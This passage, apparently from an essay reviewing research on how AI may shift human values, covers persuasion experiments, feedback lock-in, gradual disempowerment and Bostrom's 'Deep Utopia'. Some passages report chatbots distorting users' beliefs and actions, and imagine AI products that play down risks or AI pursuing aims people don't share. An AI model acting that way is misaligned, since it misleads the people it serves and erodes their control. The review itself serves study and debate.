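| Lyu and colleagues | Arguing for a moral theory | The dilemmas already discussed | Two weeks | 72% or 81%, depending on the theory |
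| Teng and colleagues | Changing a moral rating | The acts already discussed | Two weeks | Uncertain |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Encouraging humility | General humility | Two weeks | All |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Changing a political opinion | The opinion already discussed | One month | 36% to 42% |
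| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Persuading people | The opinion already discussed | Months | About 14% |

The questions asked at the end of a study matter as much as the chatbot's purpose. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough for people to forget their earlier answers, and that a lasting change therefore shows they had taken the principles to heart. But people may well remember what they decided about a striking dilemma after discussing it at length. Rahman and colleagues gave their participants a new dilemma, so remembering an earlier conclusion didn't help. Their effect might have lasted longer if they had asked about the original dilemma again, and Lyu and colleagues might have found a smaller effect if they had used 20 new dilemmas.

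An experiment could separate the two explanations. Half the participants would talk to a chatbot that argues for a principle, and half would talk for just as long to a neutral one. Two weeks later, some people in each group would judge the dilemmas they had discussed and the rest would judge new ones. If the chatbot that argued for a principle still affected how people judged the new dilemmas, they had probably learned to apply the principle themselves.

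### A changed answer or a changed value

A value applies across many situations, so a change in people's values should affect how they judge cases they have never discussed. But people's answers can improve without a more general change. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot helped people tell true news claims from false ones over four weeks. They judged claims more accurately with its help but did not become better at judging new ones alone. Similarly, someone might adopt a chatbot's verdict on one moral dilemma without caring more about consequences in general.

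People may also change a moral rating because their beliefs about the case have changed. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to bring up things such as a wrongdoer's motives, the pressure on that person and whether the harm could be undone. Participants had only one sentence about the manager who promoted his relative. If the conversation led them to imagine that his family had pressured him, they could judge him less harshly and still think just as badly of favouritism. A researcher could test this by asking about another manager and stating that he was under no pressure.

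In Lyu and colleagues' study, the chatbots argued about which moral principles people should follow, so a change in factual beliefs is a less likely explanation there. Participants also answered policy questions that went beyond the dilemmas they had discussed. The study is therefore the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change something close to a value. But participants answered the policy questions right after the conversations, and two weeks later they were asked again only about the dilemmas, so nobody knows whether the broader effect lasted.

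People's choices can be better evidence of what they value than their answers to questions, particularly when choosing means giving something up. One study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared how well a chatbot and professional fundraisers persuaded people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, researchers had the same people make another decision about donating and detected no remaining effect from either the chatbot or the fundraisers. If the conversations had made people care more about children in need, some of them should have kept giving more.

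What people think of their own desires also matters. Sadness at losing a chatbot, or a plan to find another, doesn't show whether someone approves of wanting one. Some of Kirk and colleagues' participants may have been glad to find they enjoyed this kind of company. Others may have been like Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates the craving he acts on. Asking participants whether they would keep the desire if they could choose would help distinguish the two groups.

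Using a friendly chatbot for a month also made people slightly more likely to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, but a single session had no such effect. This change in belief could lead to a change in values. Someone who comes to think that a chatbot can suffer may start to consider its interests, although many people believe that animals suffer and give that little weight.

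Records of ordinary use can show whether similar effects occur outside experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real conversations with a chatbot for signs that it had distorted what users believed, did or valued. It found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would amount to about 48,000 and 18,000 conversations daily. It found no clear case of a user's value judgements becoming distorted.

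This is reassuring about sudden changes that users report to the chatbot, but it provides little evidence about slow ones. People who act on bad advice may come back and complain, but someone whose values have shifted over a year may not have noticed, and a single conversation gives no record of what they cared about before. Detecting such a change would require asking people about their values before they start using a chatbot and again over several years.

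## How values could drift across a whole society

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in the same direction without recommending anything. Shifts in the same direction add up across a population, whereas random ones would mostly cancel out. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that over a billion people have adopted language models.

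But that effect faded within minutes. For a whole society's values to change, something has to keep renewing the influence or make its effects last. New models might learn from people whom earlier models influenced. Competition might reward people and companies that hold certain values. Or culture might stop depending on human minds to carry it, so that it no longer has to suit them. Each could produce value drift, a gradual change of values that nobody chose. Researchers have begun to collect data on the feedback between people and models. The arguments about competition and dependence rest mostly on history and on reasoning about a future economy.

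### Models that learn from people they have influenced

Developers train language models on human writing and then adjust them toward the answers people prefer. People repeat some of the models' output in their own writing, which developers then use to train the next models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make people agree more and feel surer of their views without anyone learning anything new.

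When chatbots learn from their users, users can count the same evidence twice. Suppose Omar tells a chatbot that most strangers would return a lost wallet. A later version, trained partly on conversations like his, tells him the same. Omar takes this as independent confirmation and grows more confident, and the next version learns from his new confidence.

In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of lost wallets that strangers return. At each step, everyone makes a new and slightly inaccurate observation. They tell an AI what they believe and how sure they are, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The people don't talk to each other. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's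 own, and 0 means ignoring it. If there are N agents, counting the AI, the group will settle on a false answer with probability 1 when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and will otherwise reach the truth.

The left side is the factor by which old evidence grows in influence each time it goes round the loop. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, it is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so an observation counts for four times as much after each round trip. The earliest observations have gone round most often, so they outweigh the rest, and any error in them becomes permanent. If both weights are instead below 0.1, old evidence loses influence with each trip and new evidence outweighs it.

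The weights probably shrink as the number of users grows, so lock-in is less certain for a chatbot with millions of users than this condition suggests. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. If the AI gave all its users combined only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the left side would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the AI more than themselves, as some do on at least some subjects. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking, and whatever an AI learns from sources other than people, would work against lock-in.

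This model fits values less well than it fits beliefs about wallets, because there is no agreed measurement for correcting someone who cares too little about honesty. People might therefore lock in their values more easily than their factual beliefs, though it is less clear what would make those values false.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions expressed in words. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions based on posts from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for young people. The same model also played an authority that the simulated people took for an expert, although its opinions came from them. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme, which is odd because averaging mixed opinions should lead to the middle. Language models tend to favour popular opinions, which may have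 pushed each group towards one side. But the result may reflect how this model behaves more than how people do, because it played everyone and its instructions set how much each simulated person trusted the authority.

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree from general to specific, where baptism, for example, should be closer to communion than to taxation. Messages score 1 for diversity if their concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

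Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. If the feedback hypothesis is right, the trend should also turn downward when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. It did so at all three replacements for which Qiu and colleagues had data. Among the most active 1% of users, replacements were also associated with lower diversity on all six measures they tried, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

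These drops are hard to interpret because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from recent users, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops and call for randomised trials, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Even a solid result of this kind wouldn't be enough to show a change in values, because people's messages mainly show what they are asking about, and people who ask about the same topic, such as abortion, can disagree completely.

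### Whether variety is shrinking

The clearest losses of variety so far are in writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI help made individual writers more creative but their stories more alike. The effect may go beyond style, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that using AI in science can change the conclusions scientists draw. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that the opinions in models' output tend to reflect only a small part of the world.

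Groups of people and AI systems seem to keep more variety than groups of AI systems alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed groups. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), even a neutral AI influenced like-minded groups more than varied ones, possibly because it introduced a perspective that the like-minded groups lacked. That kind of influence could make them more varied.

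Personalised chatbots might also help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt to an AI while the AI adapts to them. When all the writers share one AI, their language becomes more alike, and retraining the AI on their writing speeds this up. Personalised versions can preserve the differences between writers. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, one person and one AI reach lock-in when λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. A society of such pairs could stay varied even though each person was locked in.

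None of this shows that AI is making people's values more alike. The participants in Rahman and colleagues' study did not converge on a common ranking of values. The researchers advise anyone who claims that people are becoming more alike to specify whether they mean in what people write, in the direction their priorities shift, or in how strongly they express those priorities.

### Values that spread because they win

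A value can also spread because people who hold it do better than people who don't, which is how Ian Morris explains the values of farming and industrial societies. *Who's in Charge?* describes how AI could start a similar process. Teams that rely heavily on AI might produce work that expresses different values than it would if people did it on their own. If these teams are also more efficient, they will take over more of the economy and culture, and their values will spread with them. For example, a newspaper that lets AI choose stories to keep readers on the page might survive while one with human editors closes, even if the owners and readers of both thought the editors made better choices.

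The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry, that selection among cultures has become too weak. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which summarises a talk he gave in 2024, Hanson claims that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. One reason might be that nearly everyone in a society shares some of its features, such as what it honours. If such a feature is harmful, nobody inside the society can do better by lacking it, so only competition with other societies will remove it.

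Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that culture stays adaptive only if variety and selection are strong enough to keep up with changes in the environment and with drift inside each culture. He thinks they were strong enough three hundred years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely independent and reluctant to change, and war and other pressures often eliminated those that worked badly. The world's population took about a thousand years to double, so the environment changed slowly. Now there are far fewer cultures, war and famine put less pressure on them, and they have to adapt to much faster change. Hanson concludes that they will drift toward values that make them worse at surviving.

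His main example is falling birth rates. He thinks insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace today's dominant culture. He finds this conclusion painful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him saying that his culture's songs and festivals bring tears to his eyes, but that he can no longer be loyal to its norms and status markers.

A value can spread even if it leads the people who hold it to have fewer children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes an early attempt to explain why Italian women, who had around five children on average, began having fewer in the nineteenth century. If a preference for small families passed only from parents to children, it would tend to die out, because those who held it would have fewer children to teach. But people also learn from neighbours, teachers and friends, so the preference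 can still spread.

Whether this is bad is a separate question, because "adaptive" here means good at surviving and spreading. Many of those Italian women may have been glad to have fewer children. Christine Korsgaard's objection to Morris applies to Hanson too, since people can learn which values will win without learning which ones to hold. But Hanson could accept the objection and still warn people that a culture they love won't last.

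Other critics think "drift" is the wrong word. Values in rich countries have moved fairly steadily toward more equality and less religion, whereas random changes would have no consistent direction. This weakens Hanson's account of the cause more than his conclusion, because a steady trend can also lead a culture to decline. His premise about variety seems more vulnerable, because surveys suggest that countries' values have been moving apart since 1981, not simply merging into one global culture. Companies, families and religious groups also compete within each country, so selection takes place at more levels than the two Hanson compares.

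AI could ease or worsen the problem Hanson describes. If everyone consulted the same few models, there would be less variety for selection to work on. But companies run largely by AI might compete harder than human-run ones, which would strengthen selection again. Hanson has written that he would be a little more hopeful if human-level AI arrived before the present civilisation fell. Competition between companies would favour values that help the companies, though, and people might not like those any better than the values Hanson wants to escape.

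### Culture that no longer needs people

Companies that ran largely on AI would also need fewer people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't work without humans. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that depends on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers would undermine itself if it ruined them all. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

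According to the paper's argument about culture, every story, song and belief has until now needed human minds to remember it and pass it on. A belief that led its followers to starve would soon die out. AI can now write stories, choose which ones to show people and learn from the results. If AI also did the work that kept society going, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it. In a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, warned that culture is becoming an "independent replicator", with ideas passing from machine to machine, and may drift in directions that are bad for humans.

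Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. People who no longer earn wages have less say in the films and news that companies produce, and politicians have less reason to protect people the culture treats as useless. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but have little influence compared with AI, from absolute disempowerment, in which they might struggle to meet even their basic needs.

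However, culture's dependence on humans has never protected them strongly, because a culture can persist without serving people's needs as long as enough of them stay alive and productive. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, although it crippled women, who then bound their daughters' feet. It survived because those women could still work and raise children.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the paper, accepts that this constraint would disappear once AI replaced human labour. The critic still doubts that culture would become harmful to people. AI might supply most of it, but humans would own the capital and so decide what sells. People who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The change would also be slow enough for people to see it coming and respond. The critic thinks it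 much more likely that a few humans would end up with most of the power than that every human would lose it.

This reply depends on the idea that what people want limits how far culture can drift. But people learn what to want partly from their culture, so their wants could drift along with it. They also learn from their culture what flourishing looks like. Someone who spends every evening with an AI companion might seem lonely to neighbours today but enviable to neighbours in 2060.

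The critic also tries to make the strongest case for the paper's conclusion, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people gain an advantage over each other by handing more control to AI that doesn't quite share their aims. Many then come to believe that the AI's projects are worthwhile, because this justifies what they are already doing. They stop caring much about the distant future and choose AI products that play down the risks. Those who object use AI less and lose ground. Selection and the loss of dependence together change people's values to fit the way they compete.

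Defenders and critics disagree most about whether AI that faithfully served each user would prevent such drift. Duvenaud thinks competition could still force everyone into a race to the bottom, much as countries can arm against each other even though all would prefer peace. The critic replies that truthful AI would warn people about the race and help them negotiate an end to it. That would work if better advice for everyone makes such problems easier to solve, but better advisers might also find cleverer ways to gain an advantage.

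Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the slide but none that slows it. Jedlička expects people to organise against changes they dislike, as they have with earlier technologies. How they react will also depend on what they believe about AI. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause great upheaval before anyone builds it.

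This is a good objection to the claim that people would quietly lose their income and political power, because they would probably notice and resist. It is weaker against the claim that their values would drift, because that drift can change what they want to resist.

Data can't settle this yet, because AI doesn't run any economy or culture without people. The evidence that models influence people's opinions and writing supports one early step in the argument, but most of the later steps are untested.

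### When people can edit what they want

A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argues that values could still drift, perhaps faster, even if AI does exactly what people ask and nobody loses power to it. The writer expects superintelligent AI to develop drugs, brain implants and gene editing that can change what people want. People would use these on themselves, AI would serve their new desires, and people would then decide on further changes. The post compares this to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weather vane on its front points.

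The writer argues that people's inherited traits now pull them back when culture strays too far, and that gene editing could remove this restraint. If blue cheese became fashionable, parents could give their children a permanent taste for it, and those children could pass it on. The same could happen with romantic fidelity or concern for strangers. Most people might approve of every change at the time, yet the people who made the first ones would be appalled by the eventual result. The writer calls the probability of such an outcome "P(WEIRD)" and guesses that it is roughly 50%.

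One commenter replied that rational people wouldn't let this happen. New facts can give someone a reason to change the means they use, but a person who wants something for its own sake has good reason to keep wanting it. The writer answered that many people pay hundreds of dollars a month for Ozempic, a drug that makes them less hungry. The commenter pointed out that they do this to become healthier or slimmer, so they are changing one desire to serve others that stay the same. The commenter seems right about Ozempic, but the writer had a better example in religious believers who want to become more devout. They want to change what they care about most, and many would welcome a treatment that helped.

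Others in the discussion thought a superintelligent AI would see the danger and prevent it. That would depend on whose wishes it served. An AI that served the people alive at any given time would have no obvious reason to side with their great-grandparents. One that did would lock in the great-grandparents' values, including any mistakes. People might also stop on their own after correcting a few traits that suit modern life badly, such as an appetite that evolved when food was scarce. The writer agrees this could happen but knows of nothing that would make them stop there.

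## What people would want if machines did everything better

People's desires could also change without anyone editing them, because many depend on effort being useful. A man may learn French to get a job in Paris and lift weights to stay healthy. If a machine could do the job better and keep him healthy without exercise, he would have no practical reason to do either, though he might keep learning French because he had come to love it. If machines did everything better, people would have to find out, for many desires at once, which ones they would keep without a practical reason.

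The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines such a world in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that people keep AI under control and use it well, then asks what would still be worth doing.

### Losing work and losing the point of effort

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". People without jobs could still improve their lives by learning the piano, getting fit or decorating the house. He thinks a society could cope by developing a culture of leisure that taught people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation.

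"Deep redundancy" means that people have no practical reason to make an effort, even to improve themselves. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) describes two of the book's examples. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they sleep, so nobody would need to exercise. AI could put knowledge and skills directly into their brains, so nobody would need to study.

These reasons for effort would not all disappear at the same time. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom explains why learning would keep its purpose for longer than many jobs. To give someone a new language directly, a machine would have to read the connections in that person's brain, work out what they encode, decide how to change perhaps trillions of them without damaging other memories or altering the person's character, and then make the changes. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence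 could do this, and that until then the best ways to learn are the old ones, such as reading and thinking.

Parenting is a harder case. Johnathan Bi, the interviewer, imagines an AI that is better than any parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving comfort, and bets that most people still wouldn't hand over their children. Bostrom agrees that continuing a relationship is valuable in itself. He thinks something would be lost if a robot secretly replaced a parent, even if the child never noticed. But parents also want what is best for their children. If the machine could calm a frightened child faster, a father who insisted on doing it himself would be putting his own wish to help ahead of the child's comfort. Parents rarely face this choice today because they are usually the best help available.

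In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds its soft parts together. People have always had to earn money, pay rent and brush their teeth, and he asks what would give their lives structure if they no longer had to.

Bostrom also considers a "plastic" world, in which people can change their surroundings, bodies and minds almost at will. Nobody there would have to feel bored or useless, because anyone could remove the feeling. The blogger Scott Alexander concludes in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* that the real worry is that people might feel happy and full of purpose and be wrong about it, just as someone can feel loved by a person who is only pretending. Alexander reads Bostrom as offering a series of answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

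### The goods Bostrom thinks would survive

The Independent reports that Bostrom sets out "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experience, activity, artificial purpose and what he calls "sociocultural entanglement".

Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. Alexander suggests picturing a walk in the woods at sunrise, with as much joy as one would feel at the birth of a first child. Bostrom says that people who look down on such pleasure might change their minds if they tried it. That is probably true, but their change of mind would be weak evidence that the new view was right. Bob, who disliked conspiracy theories until a recommender system turned him into a believer, would also have approved of the change.

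Pleasure seems more worthwhile to many people when it comes from something that deserves attention, such as a beautiful painting or a deep truth. Bostrom calls this added content "experience texture". One of Alexander's examples is someone who has acquired a great critic's judgement and spends centuries reading great books. A very long life might exhaust the supply of such things. Bostrom isn't sure it would, and suggests that people could change what interests them so that they notice ever finer differences. But they could then also become fascinated by wallpaper, which makes it hard to see what the great books contribute. Simpler pleasures last better, and Bostrom points out that a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

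People could also do things for their own sake. Walking a dog needs no further aim, but a life made up only of such activities might feel shapeless, and most activities that demand skill need a goal. Bostrom therefore adds artificial purpose, which comes from goals people adopt in order to have something to pursue. A golfer, for example, decides to get a ball into eighteen holes using only clubs. Machines that could place the ball in the hole would not make the golfer's effort pointless, because using only clubs would still be part of the goal. Alexander doubts that sport would stay interesting. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years, and whoever missed the fewest training sessions would win.

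Some goals would not be artificial, because other people would set them. Suppose a bride wants her brother to write a speech for her wedding. A machine could write a better one, but she wants him to write it. Bostrom thinks traditions work the same way, since robots performing a ritual would not keep it alive. Alexander finds some versions of this gimmicky, such as a man who pledges to be sad unless his friend climbs Everest. In a plastic world, the man could also edit away his wish more easily than the friend could climb, so the climb would be necessary only as long as the man chose to keep the wish. Traditions are less vulnerable to this because no single person can cancel them, although people might drop a religious one if they learned for certain that its claims were false.

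Even if all five goods existed, people might still want their lives to matter. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life involves being oriented toward the good in a way that produces something of value. If machines produced everything better, human effort would add nothing. Bostrom replies that a person could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that isn't enough. He also suggests that pleasure and beauty could make up for lost meaning, but Hammerton objects that he doesn't explain how to weigh them against it. Hammerton also thinks Bostrom shows that lives in utopia could be meaningful under one plausible theory of meaning, but doesn't defend that theory against its rivals.

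### Games and virtual worlds

The philosopher Bernard Suits put games at the centre of utopia in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Its hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and dies in winter. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his argument that a prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only to get something better, such as survival, and would like to make as few of these sacrifices as possible. Prudence that fully succeeded would therefore make itself unnecessary, and work makes sense only because of what people do when they don't have to work.

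Suits thought people would want to play games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts. A game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line on a track. It permits only some means of reaching that goal. Its rules exclude more efficient means, such as cutting across the infield. The players accept those rules because they make the game possible. Suits called this acceptance the "lusory attitude", from the Latin word for play.

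Suits's definition of a game covers more than sport. If a computer could produce any house on request, a woman who built one by hand would be choosing an unnecessary obstacle, so her carpentry would be a game. Science would also be a game if machines had already found the answers. Suits's utopians can therefore do much of what people do now, though for different reasons.

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, reaches a similar conclusion despite having a lower opinion of work. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who think they enjoy theirs, and that society should hasten the end of work. But he thinks automating the rest of life is dangerous, because machines could deprive people of achievements, make the world harder to understand, capture their attention and manipulate them. People could become what philosophers call moral patients, who receive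 benefits but no longer make things happen.

Danaher considers two responses. People could merge with machines to stay useful, but he thinks this "cyborg utopia" carries practical and ethical risks. Vector's review, *Automation and Utopia*, adds that Danaher expects merging to keep people working and to preserve the injustices of work. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people invent and play games and explore virtual worlds. He doesn't think this means giving up reality, because much of what people call real is, in his view, already virtual. A chess title, for example, exists only because people agree on some rules, yet winning one is a real achievement.

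The virtual utopia addresses some of Danaher's worries better than others. Players have to act, so games would give people achievements and save them from complete passivity. But games would not make the outside world easier to understand or give people more say in it, such as in the decisions machines make about their city.

Suits said people should start inventing utopian games now, but Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, argues that nobody can know what those games would be like. People with unlimited time and no practical needs would have a culture too remote from ours for us to imagine, so we have no good reason to accept that their games would make an ideal life. Yorke expects even chess to bore them eventually. His objection is strong if the players are immortal and have enhanced minds, but weaker if only the machines become cleverer, because a game that a machine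 has mastered can still be difficult for a human.

### Whether chosen difficulty is enough

Suits himself doubted that people would be content. In a passage Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, the utopians come to feel that their lives, if merely games, are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses made by people are worth more than those made by computers. Eventually they ban the computers' houses, and everyone again regards carpentry and science as "vitally necessary tasks".

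One of Suits's parables describes a darker version of the same discontent. Ivan and Abdul are retired generals in a town called Rien-à-faire, French for "nothing to do". They take up games but find the rules arbitrary, so they cheat, and a game of chess turns into a brawl. They finally agree that the only contest left is a fight to the death. Mitchell reads the story mainly as a criticism of a certain kind of logic, but he also notes that the generals have lost their purpose and may simply be bored.

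The generals want higher stakes, which isn't the same as wanting to be needed. Alexander likes Bostrom's passing suggestion that a utopia could contain zones where the machines would not rescue anyone. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die, so climbing would still be dangerous, but nobody would need the climber to reach the top. The danger might be enough for people who want to test themselves, but it would not help a nurse who likes her job because patients would suffer without her. A simulated hospital would not console her, and it would be monstrous to let real patients suffer so that she could help them.

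The utopians' preference for human-made houses needn't be a delusion, though Suits treats it as one. They deceive themselves only if they think those houses are warmer or stronger. If enough people want a house that a person built, carpenters are needed, because a computer can't supply one. Bostrom mentions priests, prostitutes and politicians as workers whom customers or voters might want to be human even if machines could do everything they do. So people could become useful again if they cared more about who made a thing and less about how good it is. That change in values would have to spread widely to keep many people busy.

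### Wanting less, wanting other things and wanting rank

People without anything useful to do might simply want less. In the early 1930s the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone had lost their job when the textile factory closed. The villagers had far more free time than before, yet they borrowed about half as many library books, and their clubs declined. They were also poor and anxious, as people in Bostrom's utopia would not be, so this doesn't show that free time alone shrinks people's desires. It does suggest that people don't automatically fill empty days with the things they never had time for. (Philosophers call a preference that shrinks to fit a person's options an adaptive preference.)

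Bostrom hopes people would come to want different things. He thinks most people now give little thought to "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors, keeping up a tradition or giving their lives a beautiful shape, because hunger, injustice and unpaid bills are more pressing. If those problems went away, the quiet values might matter more. However, his own example of what the very rich want is a longer yacht, even though they already have few pressing needs.

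The computer scientist David Bau thinks people would have to become better at wanting. In *The Art of Wanting* (2026), he divides this skill into understanding what a choice would lead to, specifying that choice and recognising whether the result is what one had in mind. A traveller who asks only for the cheapest way from Boston to Los Angeles hasn't specified enough, because the cheapest way might kill him. Bau expects wanting well to become people's main work. Machines can help with all of it, but he thinks they lack the authority to decide what matters because they have nothing to lose.

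Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, replied that he didn't recognise this rich process in himself. Bau had compared AI's goals to a plant's tendency to grow toward the sun, and Jones said he was a plant growing toward the sun too. Bau answered that authority comes from having to live with the consequences and doesn't depend on any special inner experience. But people who have the authority to choose can still get out of practice at choosing. A king can have the last word on everything and let his ministers tell him what to say. If machines became better at predicting what people would be glad of, many people might likewise let machines decide what they should want.

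Abundance is least able to satisfy the desire for status. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first must build again, and no amount of wealth can satisfy both. He thinks such competition partly explains why people work only about a quarter less than they did when Keynes predicted that growing wealth would nearly free them from work.

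The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom underestimates this. People can't all come first, and they can't all control one another. Schwitzgebel also argues from evolution that once any AI can copy itself and pass on its traits, the lines that copy themselves fastest will multiply until they run short of energy and space, even if they spread outward at nearly the speed of light. Nobody could turn a mountain into sweets on a whim if ten thousand other superintelligences had plans for it. He concludes that the future would contain plenty of difficult and important things to strive for.

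But competition makes effort useful only for those who can affect the result. A human who wanted a share of the mountain would get more of it by asking a machine to compete for her. Bostrom makes the same point about money, saying that some people will always want more but that this doesn't mean they could get it by working. People who wanted to earn status through their own efforts would need contests that excluded machines, which would again be games. Status would probably become a larger part of what people strove for, even if nobody wanted it more than before, because they could get so many other things by asking machines.

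### Needing one another less

If people could get most things by asking a machine, they would also have fewer reasons to ask each other. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, a talk for a general audience, presents this as one of AI's main effects. The speaker expects the most significant changes to come from tools that serve people's interests too well, and thinks the fear of machines threatening human survival is misplaced.

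The argument is that people now rely on each other for income, practical help, advice and comfort, but would do so less as machines became better at providing these. With less practice, people would become worse at helping each other, which would make the machines still more attractive. Eventually, people would care less about one another. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, described an early sign of this. A friend told him that she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she didn't feel that way about some of her other friends.

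People could still love each other in a world where machines met all their practical needs. They often love those they have no use for, such as a grandfather who can no longer remember their names. Bostrom thinks relationships are among the likeliest sources of purpose in such a world, because part of what people value in them is the connection to one particular person. Some relationships might even improve if people no longer needed each other. A woman who stays with her husband only because she can't afford to leave would be better off if she could afford to.

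However, many attachments begin with need. Two neighbours who share a car during a bus strike might become close friends over the next ten years. If each had a self-driving car, they might never have spoken. Mill observed that people who first want money as a means can come to love it for itself, and the same seems true of friends. If so, when people no longer need each other's help, existing friendships could survive, but fewer new ones might form. This would mainly affect people who grew up after machines had become better helpers, and they might not miss the friendships they never had.

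Bostrom suspects the belief that it is better to spend time with real people may partly reflect how older generations grew up. Greenberg says it would matter to him whether an AI companion was conscious, but Bostrom thinks people in the habit of talking to one would eventually stop asking whether it was. He doesn't claim this would be good, and he says it is hard to tell whether the disgust many people feel at the idea is a prejudice or points to something of real value.

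### Go, chess and mathematics

A few groups have already had to decide whether to keep doing something that a machine does better, and chess players have had the longest to get used to it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years ordinary computers could beat anyone. People did not lose interest in playing. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, although that figure overstates the number of active players, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and a popular television series. Players also treat computer help much as Suits would have predicted. Websites ban members who use it, because someone who copies a computer's moves hasn't won in the sense that players care about.

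In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019 at the age of 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with the Korean professionals' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But in 2024 he told The New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game after losing to AlphaGo.

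Lee's remark shows that players can want different things from the same game. Those who want to beat other people, or to play better than last year, can still do so, but nobody can now be the best there is. Only a few people could ever have reached that goal, which may be why one of the greatest players gave up while millions of ordinary ones carried on.

The professionals who kept playing Go got better. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and three colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these tended to be good. This counts against Yorke's expectation that a game would become less interesting once mastered, at least when a machine has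 mastered it. But the study measured how well people played, not how much they cared, and some of the improvement may come from memorising what programs recommend.

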